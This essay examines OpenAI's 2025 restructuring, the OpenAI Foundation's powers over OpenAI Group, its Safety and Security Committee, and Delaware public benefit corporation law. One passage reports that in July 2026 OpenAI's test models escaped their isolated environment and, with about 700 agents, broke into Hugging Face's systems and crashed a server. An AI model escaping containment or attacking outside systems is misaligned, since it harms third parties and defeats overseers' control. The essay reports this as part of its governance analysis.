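# Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer on OpenAI's Nonprofit Control and Public Benefit Corporation

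## Mayer and OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025

Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer is a law professor at the University of Notre Dame who studies how American law governs nonprofit organizations. A charity founded in 2015 controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders had planned for some months to end that control, but they dropped that part of the plan on May 5, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the charity would stay in charge and that the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The change took effect on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI exchanged its old profit-capped interests for ordinary shares, a step known as the recapitalization. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group.

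### Mayer's work

After Stanford and Yale Law School, Mayer clerked for a federal judge in Pennsylvania, then joined the Washington law firm Caplin & Drysdale, where he worked mainly on tax questions for nonprofits. He moved to Notre Dame in 2005 and became a full professor in 2011. His Notre Dame Law School faculty page, *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*, lists more than forty publications, many of them on churches, lobbying and elections. A few are closer to OpenAI's situation: "Taxing Social Enterprise" (2014, with Joseph Ganahl), "Fragmented Oversight of Nonprofits in the United States" (2016) and a chapter on fiduciary principles in charities (2019). Social enterprise usually means business that pursues a social aim along with profit, and the PBC is one legal form for it.

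He was also a contributing editor of the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog when it started in December 2007, according to TaxProf Blog (2007). According to the journal's summary of *The Rising of the States in Nonprofit Oversight*, Mayer (2016) expected a real advance in state enforcement as the states organized among themselves.

The University of Notre Dame's *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer* lists dozens of press quotations, none of them about OpenAI. No article or blog post by him about the company has been found, including on the May 2025 announcement or the October 2025 result. Three other nonprofit scholars, Jill Horwitz, Rose Chan Loui and Ellen Aprill, have provided much of the legal commentary. Aprill has written with Mayer on churches and on tax exemption.

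### Nonprofits, purposes and duties

A nonprofit corporation has a board of directors that runs it, but no owners. It may earn a great deal of money but cannot pay it out to shareholders. The law requires it to use its assets for the charitable purpose stated in its founding documents. Mayer has made this point in other settings. Discussing a charity that risked straying into election campaigning, he told a reporter that "their articles of incorporation control their legal status". He asked of a nonprofit that paid for conservative influencers' security, "Why is this a charitable activity?"

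OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which includes developing it safely. AGI means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The board cannot change the nonprofit's purpose simply by voting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) explains that a board that wants to dissolve a charity or alter its purposes has to follow the bylaws and state law, which typically means notifying regulators.

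Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary company they owe that loyalty to the company and its shareholders, while in a charity they owe it to the organization and its purpose. Because a purpose cannot sue directors who neglect it, state attorneys general can do so instead. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, as Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings noted in a statement published as WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

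The duties of a PBC's directors fall somewhere between those of a charity's directors and those of an ordinary company's. Suppose a new AI model would earn billions of dollars, but its makers have some doubts about its safety. A charity's directors have to ask whether releasing it serves the charitable purpose. An ordinary company's directors can focus on how the release would affect the company's value. A PBC's directors have to balance the returns, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, and two honest boards could weigh these differently.

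Sources disagree about how binding the PBC form is. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". Chan Loui and Horwitz's Bloomberg Law article, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), describes it as a for-profit company that "may consider the public interest". Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### From the 2015 charity to the December 2024 plan

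OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. The founders' stated goal, quoted in TIME's timeline of the company, was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Research at the scale they wanted needed more money, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control.

The subsidiary could take investors' money, but on odd terms. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It could also reinvest all its cash without owing investors any distributions, as ProMarket describes. Horwitz pointed out to TIME that the operating agreement, the contract that sets a company's internal rules, warned investors that the business "might never turn a profit" and encouraged them to think of their money "in the spirit of donations".

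The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, which is a generous limit. An estimate in ProMarket puts the total investment under the capped structure at more than $20 billion. If the same cap had applied to all of that money, investors could have taken more than $2 trillion before the remainder reached the nonprofit. The cap would therefore have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable enterprises in history. It was meant for that case, so that if AGI produced wealth on such a scale, the charity would collect the excess instead of the investors.

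Nonprofit control was tested most severely in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within days, and a largely new board took over. One speaker in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, concluded that the old board "ultimately was toothless", which is a little too simple. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it lacked a workforce that would stay afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives a reason for this, which is that the employees had an interest in cashing in on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Rules about who appoints whom do not remove an incentive of that size.

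By November 2024, OpenAI was reportedly taking steps to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer control (Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui 2024). Investors had made $6.6 billion of new funding conditional on the conversion happening within two years.

OpenAI set out its plan in a blog post on December 27, 2024. It wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the business would become a Delaware PBC, and the nonprofit would give up control of it, keep a shareholding and concentrate on making grants.

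### The objections

Chan Loui and Horwitz objected in February 2025 that this reversed the existing structure, because it took away the nonprofit's powers and loosened the obligations on the business. They argued that OpenAI could abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist. The usual ground for releasing charitable assets from their purpose is that the purpose has become impossible or impractical to carry out, and a company raising billions of dollars to build AGI would have trouble showing that.

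In April a larger group made the case publicly in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, signed by former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories urged the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and demand an explanation. Altman had testified to Congress in 2023 that the governance safeguards were important to the mission, and the signatories asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles to it by 2024. Fortune reported that they also sent the letter to the nonprofit's directors. Less than two weeks before the letter, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to let them give their views on a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

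Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told LAist that the nonprofit form had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and to pay employees in equity. This is a good argument for ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending nonprofit control, since a company can issue them and still let one holder choose its directors.

### What the May announcement promised

On May 5, 2025, Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control. He wrote that OpenAI made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and holding discussions with the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) restated the plan in a letter to California's attorney general. The nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI, and the for-profit company would become a PBC with the same mission.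 The nonprofit would also be "a large shareholder" of the PBC, which would give the nonprofit more resources.

In his letter to employees, Altman also announced a change that drew less notice. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would replace its "current complex capped-profit" arrangement with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He described this as a simplification and denied that it was a sale. But it would remove the cap, which had reserved the largest conceivable gains for the charity. The May 5 reversal was therefore only partial, because OpenAI kept nonprofit control but still planned to adopt the PBC and ordinary shares proposed in December.

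OpenAI did not specify what it meant by "control", which can mean the right to appoint every director, a majority of the votes, or a veto over particular decisions. It also did not say how large a stake "a large shareholder" would hold. Its promise that the PBC would have the same mission did not settle what the PBC's directors should do when the mission conflicted with the shareholders' interests.

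Chan Loui saw potential in the announcement, but everything depended on details that OpenAI had left "worryingly vague", according to 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, which introduced an interview with her. Aprill worried more about the people in charge. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), she said that one can have all the right rules and structure, "but it comes down to the board doing its duty", and added that money is very enticing. Horwitz drew on the history of nonprofit hospitals that merged with for-profit ones and called for outside oversight, paid for by the company.

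The sharpest criticism concerned the business's own directors. In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the operating agreement of OpenAI's existing company required it to put the charitable mission above all else. A PBC's directors have no such primary duty unless the company's certificate of incorporation adds one. So even if the nonprofit kept control, the business could change from a company that had to put the mission first to one that had to balance it against other things. The signatories added that a controlling shareholder would not have enough power to correct this.

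The litigator Tyler Whitmer co-wrote the letter. 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, an interview with him, introduced the promise of control as "in itself largely meaningless". That seems too strong, because under the December plan the nonprofit would have been a grantmaker with no say over the business, and even a loosely worded commitment to control gave the attorneys general something to hold OpenAI to. But the point about directors' duties stands. Under the default rules, a PBC's board could have kept to the May announcement and still given the mission less weight than the old company was required to.

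### The result of October 28, 2025

Filling in the details took almost six months. Jennings called the process "a long and intensive negotiation". On October 28 she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conditionally signed off on the restructuring, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that day. Microsoft, an early investor that could have blocked the deal, agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

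The Foundation kept control and received ordinary equity, so it now shares in any rise in OpenAI Group's value in proportion to its holding. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received little until investors reached their limits, and everything after that. The Foundation also received a warrant for significant additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could increase its fraction of the company. Even then, other stockholders would keep their part of any further gains, all of which would have gone to the charity under the cap. The charity probably does better than before if the company grows moderately, and worse if it grows enormously, which is the case the founders designed the cap for.

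The critics got part of what they had asked for on duties. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two attorneys general. Among the most important, the group thought, was a requirement that OpenAI Group's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The group still considered the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Whitmer similarly called the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public, and the December 2024 plan a "flagrant misappropriation" that the attorneys general had averted.

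Others remained opposed, including a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits. A jury dismissed Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

OpenAI said in December 2024 that it was restructuring because investors needed conventional equity. Investors received that equity in October 2025 and accepted that the nonprofit would remain in control.

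## What the nonprofit can and cannot control

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit ran the business directly. It owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, with the power to "control and govern" the for-profit subsidiary, as Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in its May letter to the attorneys general. The nonprofit's board could therefore make any business decision itself, including dismissing the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation no longer has that general authority. It has a list of specific powers over OpenAI Group, and OpenAI Group's own board and managers hold the rest.

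### Appointing directors

The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's board comes from Class N common stock, a special class of shares that only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not oppose the recapitalization, sets out the conditions. The Foundation's board alone appoints the members of OpenAI Group's board for as long as the Foundation keeps these shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

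Class N shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's 26% stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. OpenAI also keeps raising money, which can reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of this money bought new shares, the stake fell to about 22.3%. The fundraising did not change the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

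The Foundation can also protect this position, because OpenAI Group needs its written approval to issue more Class N shares, to weaken the rights attached to them, or to create new shares that vote in director elections (with an exception for some Class B shares). OpenAI Group needs the same approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, and to sell the company or its material assets. The Foundation can use these vetoes to stop a merger but not to order one, and they do not cover prices, hiring, budgets or lobbying.

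Choosing a director is also different from instructing one, because a director has to exercise independent judgment under the duties that apply to OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain's May letter cited a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that holding most of the votes does not by itself mean a shareholder actively controls the company.

### Removing directors

The Foundation's board can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time by its own vote, according to OpenAI. OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain reported in November 2025. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of OpenAI Group's board in any twelve months.

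When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carries one vote, these shareholders together have 74% of the votes and need about 67% to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition. That would take about nine-tenths of their votes, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. If the Foundation's stake shrinks, a smaller fraction of the other shareholders' votes would be enough. The size of the stake therefore affects the Foundation's ability to defend a director, but not its power to appoint one.

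If investors removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Without the one-third limit, investors could have dismissed each new appointee until they got one they liked. Not For Private Gain still argued that any power to remove directors weakened nonprofit control, because investors could use it against directors they considered too attached to the mission.

The memorandum does not list a power to dismiss OpenAI Group's executives, a power that Not For Private Gain had asked for in May. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it would have to persuade OpenAI Group's directors to make the change, or replace them with directors who would.

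### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most direct power over the business belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. As chair, he may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer. He also receives the information the board's members regularly get and anything else they receive about safety.

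The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI Group's directors, too, may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

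The limits of this power are hard to establish. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public does not know what vote the committee needs. OpenAI has not published the contract either. Aguilar and Bracy note that OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". A release that might help someone build a biological weapon surely counts, but it is less clear whether a military contract or a cut in the testing budget does. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-first rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

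OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee of part-time directors could use this right to get its own technical staff or to have a model tested again.

### Before and after

In its May 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised nonprofit control without listing these powers. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, which summarized the company's letter from that month, the nonprofit would keep the right to fire directors but lose direct ownership and day-to-day control.

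| | 2019 to October 2025 | May 2025 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the business | The nonprofit, through its management company | The PBC's own board | OpenAI Group's own board |
| Appointing directors | No separate step: the nonprofit's board governed the business | Control promised, method not stated | The Foundation alone, through Class N shares |
| Removing directors | No separate step | The nonprofit could remove them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes within a yearly limit |
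| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board and its committee | No special power announced | The committee's approval, including a power to halt releases |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No reservation announced | No right beyond the powers above |

The last row shows that the nonprofit lost some of its control over whether to sell AGI, which the other rows can obscure. OpenAI had said that it "explicitly reserved" AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not extend to them. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Under the October terms, the Foundation could block an AGI system on safety grounds. If the system were safe but selling it would harm humanity in some other way, the Foundation would have to rely on the directors it had chosen.

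### A disputed release

Suppose OpenAI Group's managers want to release a new model. It has passed the company's tests, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Some members of the committee think OpenAI's model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and they want two more months of testing.

The committee has to learn of a danger before it can act. It depends on OpenAI Group's employees for test results. Kolter has the right to see what the company's directors see, but that helps little if nobody has told the directors about the danger. The Foundation can demand more staff and access, but it has to know what to ask for.

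Managers might then argue that the objection is outside the committee's authority. This would be hard to argue if the objection concerned an attack on a power grid. If it concerned lonely users becoming dependent on the model, managers could call it a question of product design. The unpublished contract would have to settle the dispute, because the Foundation board's final say covers staff and resources, not the meaning of "safety".

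The committee then decides. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, and all but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. If only those two objected, the other members might outvote them.

If the committee orders a halt, the company should hold the model back. Managers could still complain to the Foundation's full board, which can change the committee's authority if it gives California's attorney general advance notice. After Christiano joined, that board had eleven members, nine of whom were also directors of the company. Those nine would have to disregard the company's revenue in this decision, although they are responsible for it as company directors.

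If OpenAI Group releases the model anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or remove the company's directors. But those directors are the same nine people, so a majority of the Foundation's board would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. The committee's veto works best early, when its members know about the danger and agree on it. Each later step depends more on people who sit on both boards.

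### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit company since November 2023 at the latest.

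The failed dismissal of Sam Altman that month is the best evidence for this view. The old board had more legal power than the Foundation has today, and it still lost within days because employees threatened to leave. Employees now hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns, so a future board could face at least as much pressure. But employees would find it much easier to accept a halted model than the loss of their chief executive, because they would keep their jobs and shares and the company would release the model later. The 2023 episode is therefore stronger evidence about the board's power to replace OpenAI's leader than about its power to delay a product. Employees might resist more if a halt lasted a year.

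The directors' own interests are a further problem. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead Nubank and BNY, which are also OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that any of them would put revenue first. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies.

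The Foundation also has a financial interest in speed. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only after a steep rise in OpenAI Group's share price, could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

Voting rights that protect a charitable mission can also protect incumbent directors. If directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would protect them from investors, including Microsoft, without doing much for the public. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to help fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

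Investors cannot gain the Foundation's powers by buying shares. They can remove some of OpenAI Group's directors, but they have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board or its committee, so they cannot vote out Kolter or Christiano. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, treat the Foundation's control as real enough to threaten shareholders' returns. They urged the US securities regulator to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's planned stock market listing until the company had fully disclosed its governance risks.

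Not For Private Gain changed its view between May and November 2025, and the change helps show where control is strong. In its May letter, it argued that if the nonprofit fired a PBC's directors for weighing profit against the mission and choosing profit, their successors would face the same facts under the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. It therefore asked for a primary duty to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation. It also wanted either a contract that preserved the nonprofit's old powers or some other means of enforcement as strong as the existing oversight by the attorneys general.

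By November the group had obtained a mission-first duty for safety and security and the committee's approval right. It called the result "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier management of the business, but judged the approval right the most important improvement on the December 2024 plan. That assessment seems right. The Foundation can stop a decision on safety, and the directors it appoints may not cite profit as a reason to resist. The May objection still applies to everything else, because the Foundation can replace directors but cannot change what the law requires them to balance.

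### How the powers have worked since

In May 2026, Kolter gave the first public evidence of the committee at work when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Its requests for more information had held up a release "many other times", he said, and he reported no pushback. This directly answers Weissman, although it comes from the committee's own chair, and OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted. The committee's power is also tested much less when managers accept a delay than when they want to fight it.

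A harder case arose before any release. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain's September account, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the server and restarted the tests three days later.

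A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still inside the company. The committee could have used its authority over development to prevent it, if its members had known enough to act. The public does not know whether anyone told them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that without full-time staff and outside experts, the committee risked becoming a rubber stamp. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is hard to reconcile with the memorandum and with the nonprofit's history. ProMarket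 had described the nonprofit's primary purpose as controlling how OpenAI developed AI.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

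In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which he stressed were subjective estimates. His appointment gives the committee a member who can question technical evidence and has said publicly that the industry's precautions are inadequate, but it does not give the committee a staff.

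Christiano's arrival also brought the number of directors who serve only on the Foundation's board to two, about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the requirement as at least two such directors, including the committee's chair, within a year, which his appointment plainly meets. California's slightly different wording required at least one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already in office in October 2025, a newcomer would not count. That reading seems strained, and Not For Private Gain had itself recommended a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Choosing a newcomer did mean that no existing director had to leave OpenAI Group's board.

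Later that month OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The committee exists to secure outcomes like this. But if managers already wanted to hold the model back, we can learn little from the decision about whether the committee could have forced them to.

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. OpenAI Group cannot weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval, so the Foundation's board would decide whether to allow it. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company going public.

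## What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, but Delaware's corporation law and the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) determine their duties. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* has only eight sections, and four of them, 362 and 365 to 367, contain almost everything a court would use.

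### Three interests to balance

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. A public benefit is a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than the stockholders. The effect may be artistic, religious, medical or scientific, among other kinds. The statute sets no minimum size for the benefit, so a company could name the upkeep of a single village theater. OpenAI Group named the Foundation's whole mission as its public benefit.

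Under section 365, directors must balance the company's public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. At OpenAI Group, those people could include ChatGPT users, the company's employees, and workers elsewhere whose jobs its models take over.

The statute doesn't set weights for the three interests that directors must balance. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that a board could count all three equally, or give profit 20% and the others 40% each. They warn investors that directors could lawfully give up much of their return. But a board could also give profit 80% and the others 10% each, and nothing in section 365 rules that out in advance.

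Directors therefore have to weigh the public benefit, but they can still side with the shareholders. Chan Loui and Horwitz's description of a PBC wrongly suggests that the benefit is optional, while OpenAI's word "required" is too strong.

### How a court judges the balance

A court will treat a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor, and its last condition is easy to meet.

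The consequences of failing to balance are also mild. Delaware lets a company shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest and the certificate does not say otherwise. Fried and Reiter report that Article VIII of OpenAI Group's certificate contains this shield. So a shareholder who proved that the board had struck an absurd balance could ask a court to stop the decision, but would probably get no money from the directors.

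The public cannot sue over how directors strike the balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so nobody can bring a claim simply as a member of "all of humanity".

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on PBC directors' duties on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the plaintiffs accepted that the committee reviewing the deal was independent but alleged that it had breached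 its duties.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule does not apply to a PBC's directors because, as the law firm Fenwick explains, it would conflict with their duty to balance competing interests. Cook left open whether courts should review the reasonableness of that balance when control of a PBC is sold. Another firm, Reed Smith, notes that he dismissed every claim under the safe harbor without saying what such a review would involve.

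The dispute was over a change of control, so it did not test what happens when directors neglect the public benefit. It was the first decision of its kind and ended in dismissal, so the Chancery court had not yet held any PBC's directors liable for such neglect. According to an August 2026 essay in The Flaw, Delaware's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. The essay does not account for *Drakes Landing*, but its claim still holds because Cook did not need to define the balance to dismiss the case.

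### What shareholders learn, and when they can sue

A PBC must send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The statute does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

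Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told The Flaw that this gives boards wide discretion over how they "self-report to shareholders". He said the PBC form can slip into "greenwashing completely", though he is not hostile to the form, since Patagonia is itself a PBC. California's memorandum is stricter than the statute about reporting, because it requires OpenAI Group to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calculates that the first report was due around late October 2026.

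A shareholder who dislikes what the statement reveals may still be unable to sue, because section 367 requires plaintiffs suing to enforce the balance to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum, as a casebook on the platform H2O notes.

In October 2025 the Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion ($130 billion ÷ 0.26). The 2% stake needed to sue was therefore worth about $10 billion. An employee with $5 million in shares would have needed 1,999 colleagues with the same amount to reach it. Microsoft, with about 27%, and the Foundation could each have sued alone.

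The threshold rises with the company's value. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion. If the Foundation's share had fallen to 22.3% by then, the company was worth about $900 billion, and 2% of it was worth about $18 billion.

A stock market listing would lower this requirement. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, plaintiffs need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lesser amount is $2 million. If OpenAI Group listed at $500 billion, the requirement would drop from $10 billion to $2 million, and the employee with $5 million in shares could sue alone.

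That employee would still have to satisfy the other rules for shareholder suits and then overcome the safe harbor. Investors who think OpenAI Group is too cautious would have the same right to sue as those who think it is reckless.

### The safety and security clause

OpenAI Group's certificate departs from the default on safety and security issues. Under Article III, which Fried and Reiter quote, the directors "must solely consider the Mission" on these issues and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

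Section 365 says that a PBC's board "shall" balance three interests, but the clause leaves only one, so the two may conflict. The certificate's drafters seem to have anticipated this, writing that the directors follow the mission-only rule "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three, as if the board had struck the balance once, in advance, for every safety question. The California Attorney General's memorandum also calls the clause consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to change how a board manages the company. An investor could still argue that a certificate cannot cancel a duty the statute imposes, and *Drakes Landing* did not settle the question.

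The clause frees directors from any "liability whatsoever" for following it but sets no penalty for ignoring it. Directors who ignore it might be more exposed than those who balance badly, because the statute's leniency covers failures to balance, and a director who knowingly let revenue decide a safety question would have broken a different rule. The director's lawyers would reply, quoting the clause, that following it is itself a way of balancing. Whether they are right would also affect who can sue, because the 2% threshold applies only to suits over the balance.

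### Two decisions

Suppose testers find that a new model gives novices usable help in making a nerve agent. Fixing this would delay the release by a month and cost $2 billion in sales. This is plainly a safety question, so the directors cannot weigh the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders.

But considering only the mission does not always mean choosing caution. A director might sincerely believe that a month's delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that the lost sales would have paid for safety research. The Flaw describes the underlying reasoning that building safe AI takes capital, so profit is part of the solution. OpenAI used a similar argument to justify the restructuring. If directors may treat revenue as a means to the mission, they can justify many commercial decisions as serving it. Such a justification would be hard to defend in the nerve agent case and much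 easier where the danger was small or uncertain.

Suppose the board is setting the prices that businesses pay to use OpenAI's models, which is mainly a commercial question. Higher prices help the shareholders, hurt the customers and may spread the benefits of AI less widely. The directors have to consider all of these effects, but they could raise or cut prices and stay within the safe harbor.

The directors are more vulnerable on the requirement to be disinterested, because several run companies that buy from OpenAI. A shareholder could argue that those directors had a personal reason to keep OpenAI's prices low, though they could avoid the problem by leaving the vote to the other directors. Owning OpenAI Group's shares would not normally disqualify a director, because under Section 365 stock ownership alone does not create a conflict of interest in decisions about the balance unless it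 would do so in an ordinary company.

Many decisions are harder to classify. Fried and Reiter think that so many AI projects raise safety issues that directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. Not For Private Gain would welcome that reading but does not know whether OpenAI shares it. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to publish its interpretation and to disclose whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

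The memorandum applies the mission-only rule to all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role. When it is unclear whether the rule applies to a question, the committee can therefore bring that question under the rule by acting on it, provided it stays within its authority.

### What the old company owed

Before the recapitalization, the mission came first in every decision, from how to price a subscription to whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI told investors in its capped-profit company that the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

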